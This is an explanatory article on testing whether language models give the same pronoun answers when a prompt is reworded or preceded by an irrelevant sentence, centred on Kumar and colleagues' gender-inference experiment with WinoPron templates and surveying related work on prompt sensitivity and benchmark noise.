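# Testing whether language models answer the same when a task is reworded: gender and pronouns as a test case

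## The assumption that equivalent prompts get equivalent answers

Researchers usually evaluate a large language model by asking it a set of questions, each in a single wording, then scoring the answers and reporting the result as a fact about the model. This makes sense only if another wording with the same content would have produced the same answers, apart from chance variation. That property is called invariance. Testing for it is simple in principle, since researchers only need to change something that should make no difference and check whether the answers change.

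Take this sentence, in which a model has to replace the word BLANK with "she" or "he":

> The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash.

Customers pay, so the blank stands for the customer, whose gender the sentence leaves open. Now suppose that another sentence comes first:

> The technician told the customer she had finished the repair.

Technicians do repairs, so "she" here refers to the technician. A reader of both sentences learns that the technician is a woman but nothing about the customer's gender, because female technicians have both male and female customers. If a model writes "she" for the customer four times out of ten without the extra sentence, it should do so about as often with it.

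A pronoun's antecedent is the person or thing it refers to. Here the blank's antecedent is the customer, and the antecedent of the added "she" is the technician. The target sentence is the one with the blank. The priming sentence comes before it and contains the added "she", which is the priming pronoun. Gender inference means choosing a pronoun for someone whose gender the text doesn't specify.

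Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, and their experiment is the main case from here on. A priming sentence of this kind shifted the answers of all five freely downloadable models they tested, and the priming pronoun predicted the model's choice better than gender stereotypes about the person in the blank did.

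### From prompt to pronoun

A prompt is the whole text that a model receives, including the instructions, the passage and the list of permitted answers. The model uses the prompt to compute the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. In a hypothetical example, the model gives "she" a probability of 0.6 and "he" a probability of 0.4 for the customer. Software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

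A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. At temperature T the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, "she" comes out 60% of the time. At 0.5 the software squares each probability, so "she" comes out 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the time. At zero the software takes the most likely token, so the answer is "she" on every run.

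Running an invariance test at temperature zero removes the random draw, but Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that a single deterministic answer can hide a great deal of uncertainty in the underlying probabilities. When the model chooses between two pronouns, a rewording that lowers the probability of "she" from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the answer, but a much larger drop, from 0.95 to 0.55, doesn't change it.

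Repeated runs at temperature zero don't always agree either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why, starting with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If you add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, the computer returns 0, but if you cancel the two large numbers first, it returns 0.1. Inside a model, the order of additions can depend on how many requests the server is processing together, which changes with the traffic from other users. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Messing cites work in which causes of this sort gave accuracy scores a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

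Researchers usually create test items from templates, which are sentences with a slot that they fill in different ways while the rest stays fixed. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Kumar and colleagues took their templates from *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024), which has 360. Each template mentions someone by occupation, a second person such as a customer, and a pronoun that should refer to only one of them. An annotator who had not helped write the sentences agreed that the pronoun referred only to the intended person in 98.2% of cases.

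### One wording in place of all

Two prompts are contextually equivalent if they carry the same information for the task, given what the text has already established. (Deciding when that is true takes some care.) For the customer, the invariance assumption then comes to an equation:

P("she" | target sentence alone) = P("she" | priming sentence + target sentence)

Researchers who use one prompt per item assume that equivalent prompts would get equivalent answers, though they seldom say so. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), most evaluation work also runs that prompt only once and treats the output as the model's behaviour.

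A simple bias score is the share of "she" answers, averaged over many items. A slightly more elaborate one measures whether that share rises for roles that people associate with women. Either way, the researcher computes the score from one probability per item, measured in one wording. If an equivalent wording gives a different probability, it can give a different score, and the benchmark provides no way to tell which score describes the model.

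Adding items does not cure this. In a version of Messing's formula cut down to two terms, the variance of an average score is

σ²(items) / N + σ²(wording) / V

where N is the number of items and V the number of wordings that all the items share, such as different versions of the instruction at the top of the prompt. With a single wording V is 1, so the second term keeps its full size however large N becomes. The usual confidence interval leaves that term out. A bigger benchmark then produces a narrower interval, and the interval still ignores the choice of wording.

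The size of the omitted term varies a lot. In Messing's own analysis of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, average accuracy only ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants, and the terms involving the prompt explained 2.7% of the variance in the overall estimate. Using a single wording would therefore add little error to a rough MMLU average.

But a steady average can sit on top of unsteady answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had 13 models answer factual and mathematical questions in their original form and in several paraphrases, after automatic checks that the meaning had survived. On the factual benchmark TruthfulQA, the older model GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wordings. Taking its most frequent result across all wordings of each question, it scored 52.7%. Yet for about one question in six, that most frequent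 result differed from the result on the original wording. Gains and losses had cancelled out. (The grades were correct, incorrect and not attempted, so some of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.)

This assumption matters more for a bias test than for an average score, because researchers often want to know which individual roles are given "she" and whether those are the stereotyped ones. Rewording a prompt could change which roles those are without changing the average over all roles.

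Small changes to a prompt can still affect the accuracy of newer models, some more than others. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and smaller open models on prompts altered by typos, stray characters, added text or paraphrasing, without changing the correct answer. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging kind of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7% for GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning. Across the whole study, a single type of change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

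### Where the test comes from

Researchers used this kind of test on coreference resolution programs, which work out whom a pronoun refers to, before anyone used it on chatbots. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the gender of the pronoun. In one pair, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though she (or he) knew it was too late. The pronoun refers to the paramedic either way. Across the test sentences, human readers chose the intended person in 94.9% of their responses. Changing the pronoun's gender changed the programs' answers in 68% of pairs for a system built on hand-written rules, 28% for a statistical system and 13% for a neural network.

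*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method. Its toolkit, CheckList, includes invariance tests, which change an input in a way that should preserve its label and check that the prediction stays the same. One test changed the place names in tweets addressed to airlines, say from Cuba to Canada, which should not affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed this test in 20.8% of cases and Microsoft's in 7.0%. When two neighbouring letters were swapped to make a typo, Google's failed in 10.2% of cases and Microsoft's in 5.6%.

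Ribeiro and colleagues were inspired by metamorphic testing in software engineering, in which a tester checks the relation between two outputs instead of checking each output against a known right answer. Their test therefore works on unlabelled data, which makes it suitable for gender inference. A tester can't mark "she" as correct or incorrect for the customer, but can check whether the model's tendency to choose it changes when the prompt is reworded and the information stays the same.

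When language models follow written instructions, testers can also vary the wording of the instruction. *State of What Art?* (2024) showed that paraphrasing only the instruction changed both models' scores and their ranking. It proposed testing each model on a large collection of instruction templates and reporting the average when the goal is to measure robustness.

### Noise, wording effects and bias

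Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a researcher gives a model the customer sentence 100 times at a temperature above zero and gets "she" 40 times. Another 100 runs give 44, and the difference is due only to chance. If the true rate is 40%, about nineteen in twenty batches of 100 runs will give between 30 and 50. The remedy for this run-to-run noise is repetition, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends several trials per item.

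The researcher then adds the sentence about the technician, runs the prompt another 100 times and gets "she" 80 times. Luck does not plausibly explain a jump that large. It is a wording effect in the broad sense, meaning that the answers changed because of a change in the prompt that should not matter. Running the prompts more times would measure the effect more precisely but would not remove it.

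Bias, unlike instability, is a systematic lean towards one pronoun that the text does not justify, either overall or for particular roles. Measured against an even split, the model leans towards "he" in the bare sentence and strongly towards "she" in the longer passage, so there is no single lean to report. Instability and bias can occur separately. A model that wrote "he" for nine customers in ten under every wording would be invariant but heavily biased. One that always copied the priming pronoun would look balanced on average if half of the priming sentences contained "she" and half "he", but it would be about as far from invariant as possible.

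In real data the three are hard to separate. Noise alone can be large. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability*, variation within a single model accounted for 11% of the variance in the originality of creative answers and 34% of the variance in their fluency. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part that comes from which questions the benchmark contains and a part that comes from which answers the model samples. Estimating the sampling part directly requires repeated answers to the same question. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so their figure for sensitivity to the prompt includes some noise, and they call it an upper bound. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic settings to avoid the random draw, but given what Thinking Machines found about servers, some noise may have remained for the models they reached over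 the internet.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models to study whether models hold the values of particular cultures. They measured noise by repeating one prompt with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the random draw. They measured the effect of wording with 30 versions of the introductory instruction, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. The signal was the spread between different models' average answers. They divided the sum of the noise and the wording effect by the signal. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that they could score, which means that in those cases a model's answers varied by more than the typical difference between models.

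That is a serious problem for claims that one model's values are closer to Sweden's than another's, but less of a problem for the claim that the models lean the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad define the signal as the difference between models, so a bias common to all the models adds nothing to it, and the ratio can be high even where the bias is strong. Under the neutral instruction, all ten models that they could place on their map of cultural values fell in the self-expression half, which is nearer to Western countries.

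## Deciding which changes to a prompt should leave the answer unchanged

A changed answer counts against a model only if the change to the prompt should have made no difference, and researchers have to settle that before they run the test. For example, the prompt that Kumar and colleagues used for the customer sentence puts the passage between asterisks, which indicate bold, and instructs the model to look for a passage in bold. Deleting the asterisks is a tiny edit, but it would leave the instructions referring to bold text that is no longer there.

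### From punctuation to surrounding text

The smallest changes affect only layout and punctuation. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses versions of a prompt that differ only in whether a colon, a space or a tab follows the word "Sentence", which introduces the text the model has to classify. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 symbols as the single character separating the worked examples placed before a question. The MMLU accuracy of three small models from 2024 differed by 18.3 to 29.4 percentage points between the best and worst symbols, and a Llama model almost nine times the size of the small Llama model was no steadier.

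The gap was even wider for GPT-4o, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". This gap exaggerates the usual effect, because GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the symbols and the question mark result is four standard deviations below that. The question mark is also a doubtful choice for this test because, unlike "@", it has a meaning in a list of questions. Before treating a layout change as equivalent, a tester should check that the symbol means nothing in that position and that no other part of the prompt refers to it.

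Paraphrasing is more likely to change the correct answer. "The technician informed the customer that BLANK could pay in cash" is a fair rewording of the target sentence, but "The technician told the customer BLANK would take cash" makes the blank refer to the technician, who is the one taking payment.

Researchers often have a language model write their paraphrases, so they need a way to catch such slips. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used two other models to judge whether both versions ask the same thing, "carry the same assumptions, and admit the same answer". A further program then had to find that each version entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs of paraphrases, then repeated their analysis with a stricter filter that required independent judge models to agree. The gap between a model's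 best and worst results across wordings stayed large, so loose paraphrasing is unlikely to explain it.

Human raters don't always judge reworded prompts to be fully equivalent. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), annotators rated whether pairs of reworded instructions required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The researchers reasonably call that high, but the annotators largely agreed with one another, so careless rating probably doesn't fully explain the missing 24 points. Some of the instability measured with those prompts could therefore reflect real differences between the prompts.

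The type of paraphrase also affects how much the answers change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports on several rewordings of one text-labelling prompt. Swapping in synonyms changed the results by 3.2 percentage points, which could have been chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and the version with restructured clauses differed from the other phrasings by 8.4 to 28.1 points. A tester who tries only synonyms could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is stable.

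Some rewordings that look minor change the question. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, compared how models complete "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear [physical attribute] is" and the same line with "gendered pronoun" in place of "word". If the attribute is a moustache, "razor" is a sensible answer only to the first version. The added words restrict the permitted answers and make it obvious that gender is the topic. Gao and Kreiss chose the pair for that reason, to find out whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a bias test. Their comparison is informative about that, but a model that answers the two versions differently has not violated invariance.

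The order of the answer options is easier to handle, because a tester only has to make sure that it carries no information. Pronoun order carries none, since "she, he" and "he, she" give the same two choices. The case is less clear for a scale that runs from "not offensive" to "very offensive", because the order helps a reader see that the labels form a scale. It is also best to change one thing at a time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) kept the answer choices in their original order when rewording the questions, so that a change in the results could not come from the order.

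Finally, a tester can leave the sentence the model has to complete unchanged and add text around it, such as "The sky is blue" or the sentence about the technician. Kumar and colleagues call stability under such additions pragmatic invariance, after pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context contributes to meaning. They describe it as arguably stricter than stability under paraphrase, since the sentence itself keeps the same wording.

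The entailment check for paraphrases doesn't work here, because the two versions differ in meaning. The longer passage entails the shorter one, but the shorter one doesn't entail the longer, which also reports that the technician is a woman and has finished the repair. The tester only has to show that this extra information has no bearing on the customer's gender and that the blank still refers to the customer. Kumar and colleagues argue for this using a theory of how speakers keep track of shared information.

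### What "she" takes for granted

Linguists use the term common ground for the information that people in a conversation treat as shared, which takes more than each of them knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about the visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to them jointly, the visit becomes common ground between them.

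Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, describes presupposing something as taking it for granted, or at least acting as if one does, as part of the background that speakers share. Suppose Alice explains to Bob why she will miss a meeting: "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." She claims that she has to go to the airport, and she presupposes that she has a sister. Bob can reject the claim and still accept the presupposition, for example by answering that her sister can take a bus. The negated sentence, "I don't have to pick up my sister", also presupposes that she has a sister. If Bob didn't know about the sister, he will normally just add her to the shared background, which linguists call accommodation.

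Gendered pronouns work in a similar way. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "How old is he?" Alice takes for granted that the baby is a boy but doesn't claim it, and Bob could answer "ten months" without correcting her. Sudo's *On the semantics of phi features on pronouns* (2012) follows earlier linguists in treating a pronoun's gender as a presupposition. Sentences like "Only Mary did her homework" are evidence that gender is not part of the claim. As Bassi and Longenbaugh observe in *Features on bound pronouns*, this sentence can mean that nobody else, male or female, did their homework. If "her" added femaleness to the claim, the sentence would rule out only other girls and women.

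The priming sentence about the repair leads a reader to take it as given that the technician is a woman. A model that then fills the blank with "she" is acting as though the passage had also established the customer's gender. The test measures which gender the model supplies when the passage doesn't specify one.

Common ground includes what the passage says, but also assumptions that people share without stating them. Kumar and colleagues count gender stereotypes among these assumptions. On their account, a reader who expects a mechanic to be a man draws on common ground. They therefore expected stereotypes about the person in the blank to explain any lean the models showed, with or without a priming sentence.

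### Why the models could not answer "they"

Kumar and colleagues define two sentences as contextually equivalent if they are equally informative or, more formally, have the same truth value given the common ground. They apply this definition to answers as well as prompts. "The mechanic called to inform the customer that she had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "he" are equivalent apart from the gender that each presupposes. The version with "they" presupposes no gender and is therefore less informative, so Kumar and colleagues left "they" out of the options.

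The term "contextual equivalence" comes from a debate about when speakers should use the sentence that takes more for granted. Marty and Romoli (2020) discuss the classical principle in *Presuppositions, implicatures, and contextual equivalence*. Under that principle, two sentences compete only if they are contextually equivalent and one has a stronger presupposition. If the reader already knows from the text that the customer is a woman, "she" and "they" convey the same information, and a speaker would normally prefer "she". Otherwise, "she" adds the information that the customer is a woman.

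The same theory also suggests a drawback to excluding "they". The test sentences never specify gender, so "they" is the only one of the three pronouns whose presuppositions the text satisfies, and a careful writer would probably use it. Without it, the test measures how the model chooses between two pronouns that each presuppose a gender the text doesn't give.

Forcing a model to choose between "he" and "she" can make a small change look large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without this restriction a model would write "they" 90 times in 100, "he" 6 times and "she" 4 times, and that after the priming sentence it would write them 90, 4 and 6 times. If the forced choice keeps the same proportions between "he" and "she", the share of "she" rises from 40% to 60%, although only two answers in 100 would have changed without the restriction. The forced choice can also hide a change. When "they"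 was available, prompts that mentioned gender made the models Gao and Kreiss tested use "they" more and "he" less. A test with only "he" and "she" could not have recorded that shift.

One argument for restricting the choice to "she" and "he" is that they are the most closely matched pair of pronouns in English. With three options, a priming sentence could affect how often a model commits to any gender as well as which gender it picks, and the tester would have to separate the two effects. The restricted choice therefore suits the narrow question of whether the technician's pronoun affects the customer's. Testers can learn little from it about how often a model would assign the customer a gender in ordinary writing, and nothing about how models treat people who use other pronouns. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the second limit and present the restriction as a choice of method, not a view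 about gender.

### Is the technician's pronoun really irrelevant?

The case for expecting no change has three premises:

- The passage does not give the customer's gender.
- The pronoun in the priming sentence refers to the technician.
- The technician's gender tells a reader nothing about the customer's.

If all three hold, "she" in the priming sentence is no reason to write "she" for the customer.

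The premise about the customer's gender can withstand many objections. A reader may have expectations about customers, mechanics or nurses, but the target sentence is the same in every version of the prompt, so those expectations should affect the answer equally in each.

People can tell whether the priming pronoun refers to someone else, at least in the single sentences that the *WinoPron* annotator judged. The models seem to have been much worse at this. When Kumar and colleagues asked each model which of the two roles the blank referred to, the share of correct answers ranged from 45% for Qwen to 74% for Phi-4 and Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. If a model takes the blank to refer to the technician, "she" is the consistent choice after a sentence that calls the technician "she". Some of the shift could therefore come from misreading who is who. That would still be a failure of invariance,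 since a human reader can tell from the passage who is meant, but the error would be in keeping track of people rather than in guessing their gender.

The claim that nothing links the two genders is the weakest of the three. People who appear together in a text often share a setting, and some settings contain mostly one gender: a convent, a boys' school, a professional football team. If a technician on such a page is a woman, the customer is more likely to be one too. Kumar and colleagues give no estimate of this correlation, but simple arithmetic gives a feel for it. Say that women make up half of the technicians and half of the customers in some body of text, and that one passage in ten comes from a single-gender setting, as often female as male. After "she" for the technician, the probability that the customer is a woman is

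0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

A reader who knew these figures should raise their estimate from 50% to 55%. Raising it to 80% would be justified only if six in ten passages came from single-gender settings, which is implausible for ordinary prose about technicians and customers.

Writers, however, often give two characters different genders so that the pronouns show who is who. In "The technician said that she would let him pay in cash", the pronouns make it clear who is paying. A reporter can't choose the genders of real people, but someone making up a test sentence can choose the genders of its characters. A reader who has noticed this habit might expect "he" for the customer after "she" for the technician. Kumar and colleagues mention earlier work that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 making opposite-gender choices of this kind.

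Kumar and colleagues reply, in effect, that readers don't do this. They write that there is "no evidence" that a person would "reason across indices" (the small numbers linguists attach to words to show which pronoun refers to whom). But they did not test any people, so the lack of evidence is only weak support for their view. Their position also seems somewhat inconsistent. If an unstated belief that mechanics tend to be men belongs to the common ground, it is not obvious why an unstated belief that people in the same scene tend to share a gender could not.

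So the argument supports the claim that a reasonable reader would shift their answer only a little, if at all, and in a direction that is hard to predict. It does not establish that the right shift is exactly zero. A very large shift is still suspicious, but a shift of a few percentage points would prove little.

Which changes should leave the answer unchanged also depends on the model's task. If the task is to predict how a text continues, any correlation between neighbouring pronouns is legitimate evidence, even if it is accidental. The prompt in this experiment instead presents a passage and describes the task as "designed to be unambiguous", which suggests that the answer should be based on what the passage establishes about the person in the blank.

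### When neither answer is correct

A more basic objection is that a choice can't be wrong if there is no right answer. The passage doesn't specify the customer's gender, but the prompt requires the model to choose, and either choice is as good as the other. On this view, the model shouldn't be faulted for choosing differently on two occasions.

Either answer may be acceptable on its own, but invariance concerns what the answers depend on. An employer who chooses between two equally qualified applicants makes no mistake by hiring either one. If the choice regularly follows the gender of the previous interviewee, however, something has gone wrong, even though no single hire was a mistake. Similarly, a model can answer "she" in 40% or 60% of runs without error, but the rate should not depend on the technician's gender.

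The objection does count against generalising from pronoun choice. Where nothing in the text favours one answer, a small change in wording can change the model's choice, so pronouns may be close to a worst case. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this: for many models, changing the prompt caused more disagreement on texts where human coders had also disagreed. The pattern was statistically significant for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, both of which Kumar and colleagues tested, though its strength and even its direction varied between models. A model that gives inconsistent answers about the customer's gender might be quite consistent on a question whose answer is in the text.

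### How people react to a change of wording

Survey researchers have known for decades that people, too, can answer a question differently when it is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same; *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* cites work by Schuman and Presser from 1981. If people's answers vary as much as models' do, it would be odd to treat this variation as a defect peculiar to models.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested this by giving people and models the same reworded instructions. They sorted the rewordings in advance into neutral ones, which they expected not to change people's answers, and sensitive ones, which they expected would. The neutral rewordings reversed the order of the labels, introduced typos or changed a conjunction. The sensitive ones asked for a confidence score, added definitions or replaced the labels.

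The human part covered two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Each task had a base instruction and nine variants. Ten people answered each combination of instruction and text, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. Five models answered each combination 100 times. Li and colleagues measured how far the distribution of answers under each variant was from the distribution under the base instruction, using a distance that is zero when the two are identical.

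The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this is weak evidence that people are less stable, because most of the human figure is probably noise. Ten answers give only a rough picture of a distribution, so two groups of ten with identical instructions would also have differed. The variation between rewordings is a better comparison, and its standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. On the offensiveness task, changing a conjunction gave a distance of 0.31 for people and between 0.03 and 0.10 for the models. Reversing the labels gave almost the same distance for people, 0.32, but between 0.18 and 0.48 for the models.

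When Li and colleagues pooled all the texts in a statistical test, they still detected a change in people's answers for six of the ten sensitive variants and two of the eight neutral ones. The two neutral variants were reversed labels in the offensiveness task and typos in the labels in the emotion task. The test treats answers to different texts as independent, although each person rated about 20 texts under a single version, so some of these differences may come from who happened to be in which group. Even so, the researchers' initial list of harmless changes was only roughly right. A tester would do well to try an edit on people before calling it neutral.

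These results concern instructions for subjective labelling tasks, and they don't show what people do when the instruction stays the same but a sentence about somebody else appears before the target sentence. Kumar and colleagues cite a 1996 psycholinguistic study of English and Spanish by Carreiras, Garnham and others as evidence that readers readily infer a person's gender from a stereotyped role such as mechanic. This supports the idea that people bring expectations to the blank, but it doesn't show whether a second person's pronoun changes those expectations.

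The pronoun study has no human comparison, and Kumar and colleagues say future work should add one. This comparison would not be hard to run. One group of people would complete the customer sentence alone, a second would complete it after reading the sentence with "she" for the technician, and a third would complete it after reading the same sentence with "he". All three groups would choose between the same two pronouns. If the second and third groups' choices differed by a few percentage points, a model with a similar gap would be responding roughly as people do.

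## Building the pronoun test and recording the answers

### The sentences

The technician and the customer belong to a set of test sentences that Rudinger and colleagues first wrote in 2018, under the name Winogender, to test coreference programs. They chose 60 occupations, nearly all from earlier work on bias, for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women. They paired each worker with a second person, called the participant, such as a passenger for the paramedic. Each occupation has two templates, one where the pronoun refers to the worker and one where it refers to the participant. A template can take "she", "he" or "they", and the participant can appear as "the passenger" or as "someone", which makes 60 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 720 sentences. Ten online workers judged each sentence, and the majority chose the intended person in all but two of the 720, both of which contained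 "they".

Each occupation has two templates to catch programs that take shortcuts. A program that always links the pronoun to the worker gets exactly half of the sentences right. To catch other shortcuts, the two sentences should be identical up to the pronoun, so that only the ending shows who is meant.

Gautam and colleagues found that some Winogender pairs broke this rule. In one pair, a counselor tells a patient about a legal duty in one sentence, and the patient tells the counselor about a history of drug abuse in the other. The pronoun in both sentences refers to the person mentioned first, so a program that always picks that person would get a perfect score on this pair without reading the endings. In the revised set, WinoPron, both sentences begin with the counselor telling the patient something.

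The revision also balanced the grammatical forms. Of Winogender's 120 templates, 89 used the subject form ("she", "he"), 27 the possessive ("her", "his") and 4 the object form ("her", "him"), so a single average would mostly have reflected the subject form. WinoPron has 120 of each. FLAN-T5-xl, one of the language models that Gautam and colleagues tested, linked subject pronouns to the right person in 94.3% of cases but object pronouns in 81.9%. Bias also varied by form. A smaller model, SpanBERT-base, linked "them" to a manager too often and "their" too rarely.

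Gautam and colleagues also corrected typos, added the newer pronoun "xe", and rewrote the 17% of templates in which "they" would have needed a different verb ("he was", "they were"). All nine systems they tested scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by about ten points on average. Part of that drop comes from adding object pronouns and "xe", which are harder for many systems, so it doesn't measure how much the original flaws had inflated scores.

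The finished set has 360 templates, covering 60 pairs of people, three grammatical forms and two possible antecedents (60 × 3 × 2). Writing them was slow because many natural sentences are ambiguous. If an advisor and a student discuss "their future", the phrase could mean the student's future or the future they share. In a sentence about a doctor and a patient, "his diagnosis" could be the one the doctor made or the one the patient received. Gautam and colleagues threw out such sentences and started again.

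WinoPron still has only one pair of sentences for each combination of two people and a grammatical form. A model's answers about the technician and the customer may therefore depend as much on details of the sentences, such as repairs and cash, as on the people in them. Gautam and colleagues describe each result as one point in a distribution. Rudinger and colleagues had already warned that their sentences could reveal gender bias in a system but not prove that it has none. Similarly, a large shift on these templates shows that a model is unstable on them, but finding no shift would be little evidence that its answers are invariant on other sentences.

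Gautam and colleagues also advise caution with models trained on data from after August 2024, because the sentences may have leaked into the training text. Leakage matters less for choosing a pronoun than for finding an antecedent. Every template appears with every pronoun, so memorising the whole set should not make a model favour "she" for the customer.

### One item in five versions

To make a test item, Kumar and colleagues take a WinoPron pair, replace the pronoun in one sentence with BLANK and use the other sentence as the prime. Each template serves as the target sentence in its turn, so the blank stands for the customer in one item and for the technician in the next. Here the target sentence is again "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash", and the five context settings differ only in what comes before it:

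| Context setting | Text before the target sentence |
|---|---|
| No priming sentence | (nothing) |
| Feminine prime | The technician told the customer she had finished the repair. |
| Masculine prime | The technician told the customer he had finished the repair. |
| Unrelated sentence, true | The sky is blue. |
| Unrelated sentence, false | North is south. |

The comparison between the feminine and masculine primes is the best controlled, because the two passages are identical except that one has "she" where the other has "he". If the share of "she" answers is higher after the feminine prime by more than chance would explain, the change of pronoun caused the difference.

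This comparison can't show where the two settings lie relative to the bare sentence. A gap of 30 percentage points could arise because "she" raises the percentage, because "he" lowers it, or both. To find out, a tester has to compare each setting with the one that has no prime, and that comparison is much less clean. The sentence about the repair introduces a gendered pronoun, but it also adds ten words, reports an event and mentions both people a second time.

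It also makes the passage repetitive. WinoPron's pairs are identical up to the pronoun, which works well when a program sees one sentence at a time. Here, the prime and the target sentence both start with "The technician told the customer", followed by "she" in the prime and by the blank in the target. Few people would write two such sentences in a row. Language models learn in training to continue patterns, and the obvious way to continue this one is with another "she". Both primes have the repetition, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it may enlarge the effect, and a prime with a different opening might produce a smaller one.

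Kumar and colleagues included the unrelated sentences to show what happens when any text at all is added, because earlier work had found that models react to stray words regardless of meaning. The difference between the results for the two sentences gives a rough idea of how much the choice of unrelated sentence matters. But they are poor matches for the primes, because they have four and three words instead of ten, contain no people or pronouns, and share no wording with the target sentence. One of them is also false, which might lead a model to treat the passage as a trick. If "she had finished the repair" changes the answers more than "The sky is blue" does, the gender of the pronoun is one possible reason among several.

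### Priming sentences that would close the gaps

A tester could separate most of these reasons with a few extra primes. The following ones are suggestions and were not part of the experiment:

| Added priming sentence | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| The technician told the customer the repair was finished. | How much do length, topic and repetition matter without a gendered pronoun? |
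| The technician told the customer they had finished the repair. | Does any pronoun have an effect, or only a gendered one? |
| The technician, a woman, told the customer the repair was finished. | Does the technician's gender matter when there is no pronoun to copy? |
| The technician told the customer her tools were in the van. | Does the model repeat a word, or a gender? |
| The gardener told the neighbour she had trimmed the hedge. | Does the pronoun have to refer to someone in the target sentence? |

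The sentence without a pronoun is the most important one. In an invented example, a model answers "she" in 40% of runs with no prime, 50% after "the repair was finished" and 80% after "she had finished the repair". The feminine prime seems to add 40 points, but the prime without a pronoun adds 10, so only 30 can be attributed to "she".

The version with "they" would be easy to add, because WinoPron's templates already accept it. It changes only one word of the original prime. But "they" could also mean the technician and a colleague, and Gautam and colleagues name singular "they" as their biggest source of ambiguity. It makes sense to run this version alongside the one with no pronoun and see whether the results agree.

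The two halves of a WinoPron pair use the same grammatical form. In the customer item, the priming pronoun, "she", is also a permitted answer, so a model can produce the shift just by repeating a word it has seen. The sentence about the tools avoids this, because after "her tools" the model would have to carry over the gender and change the form.

Another kind of control uses sentences with a known right answer. In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2024), McMilin made such controls from the Winogender sentences by replacing the participant with "the man" or "the woman" in some versions. For example, a sentence about a doctor warning a patient became one about a doctor warning a woman. When the blank refers to that person, the text determines the pronoun. McMilin then added an irrelevant date, either early or late, and measured how much the probability of a feminine pronoun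 changed.

In the sentence about someone who would be at risk without a vaccination, changing the date moved the probability from RoBERTa-large, an older language model, by 9.3 percentage points when the person was "the patient", compared with 0.1 points for "the man" and 0.5 for "the woman". The pattern held for most of the other occupations. For a version of GPT-3.5, the probability moved by no more than half a point on 95% of the sentences that specified the person's gender, and by more than that on 74% of the sentences that did not. The difference between the two groups of sentences was much less clear for several other models.

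The same step would be easy to add to the pronoun test. A tester would change "the customer" to "the woman" in both sentences and keep "he" for the technician. A model that then writes "he" for the woman is either confusing the two people or ignoring the text. A model that writes "she" here but copies the technician's pronoun when the text says only "the customer" has a milder problem, since it uses the irrelevant word only when the text doesn't indicate the customer's gender. Both models fail the invariance test, and a tester couldn't tell them apart without the known-answer version.

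### Asking for the pronoun

Kumar and colleagues' prompt begins with general instructions, followed by the passage and the two permitted pronouns in square brackets. Some of its wording closely matches the instructions that Gautam and colleagues gave their human annotators, including "do not reorder the data". That request made sense for people filling in a spreadsheet, but the model gets only one passage and has nothing to reorder. The request probably does no harm, and it can't explain differences between the five settings because it appears in all of them. However, the whole experiment uses only this one wording of the instructions.

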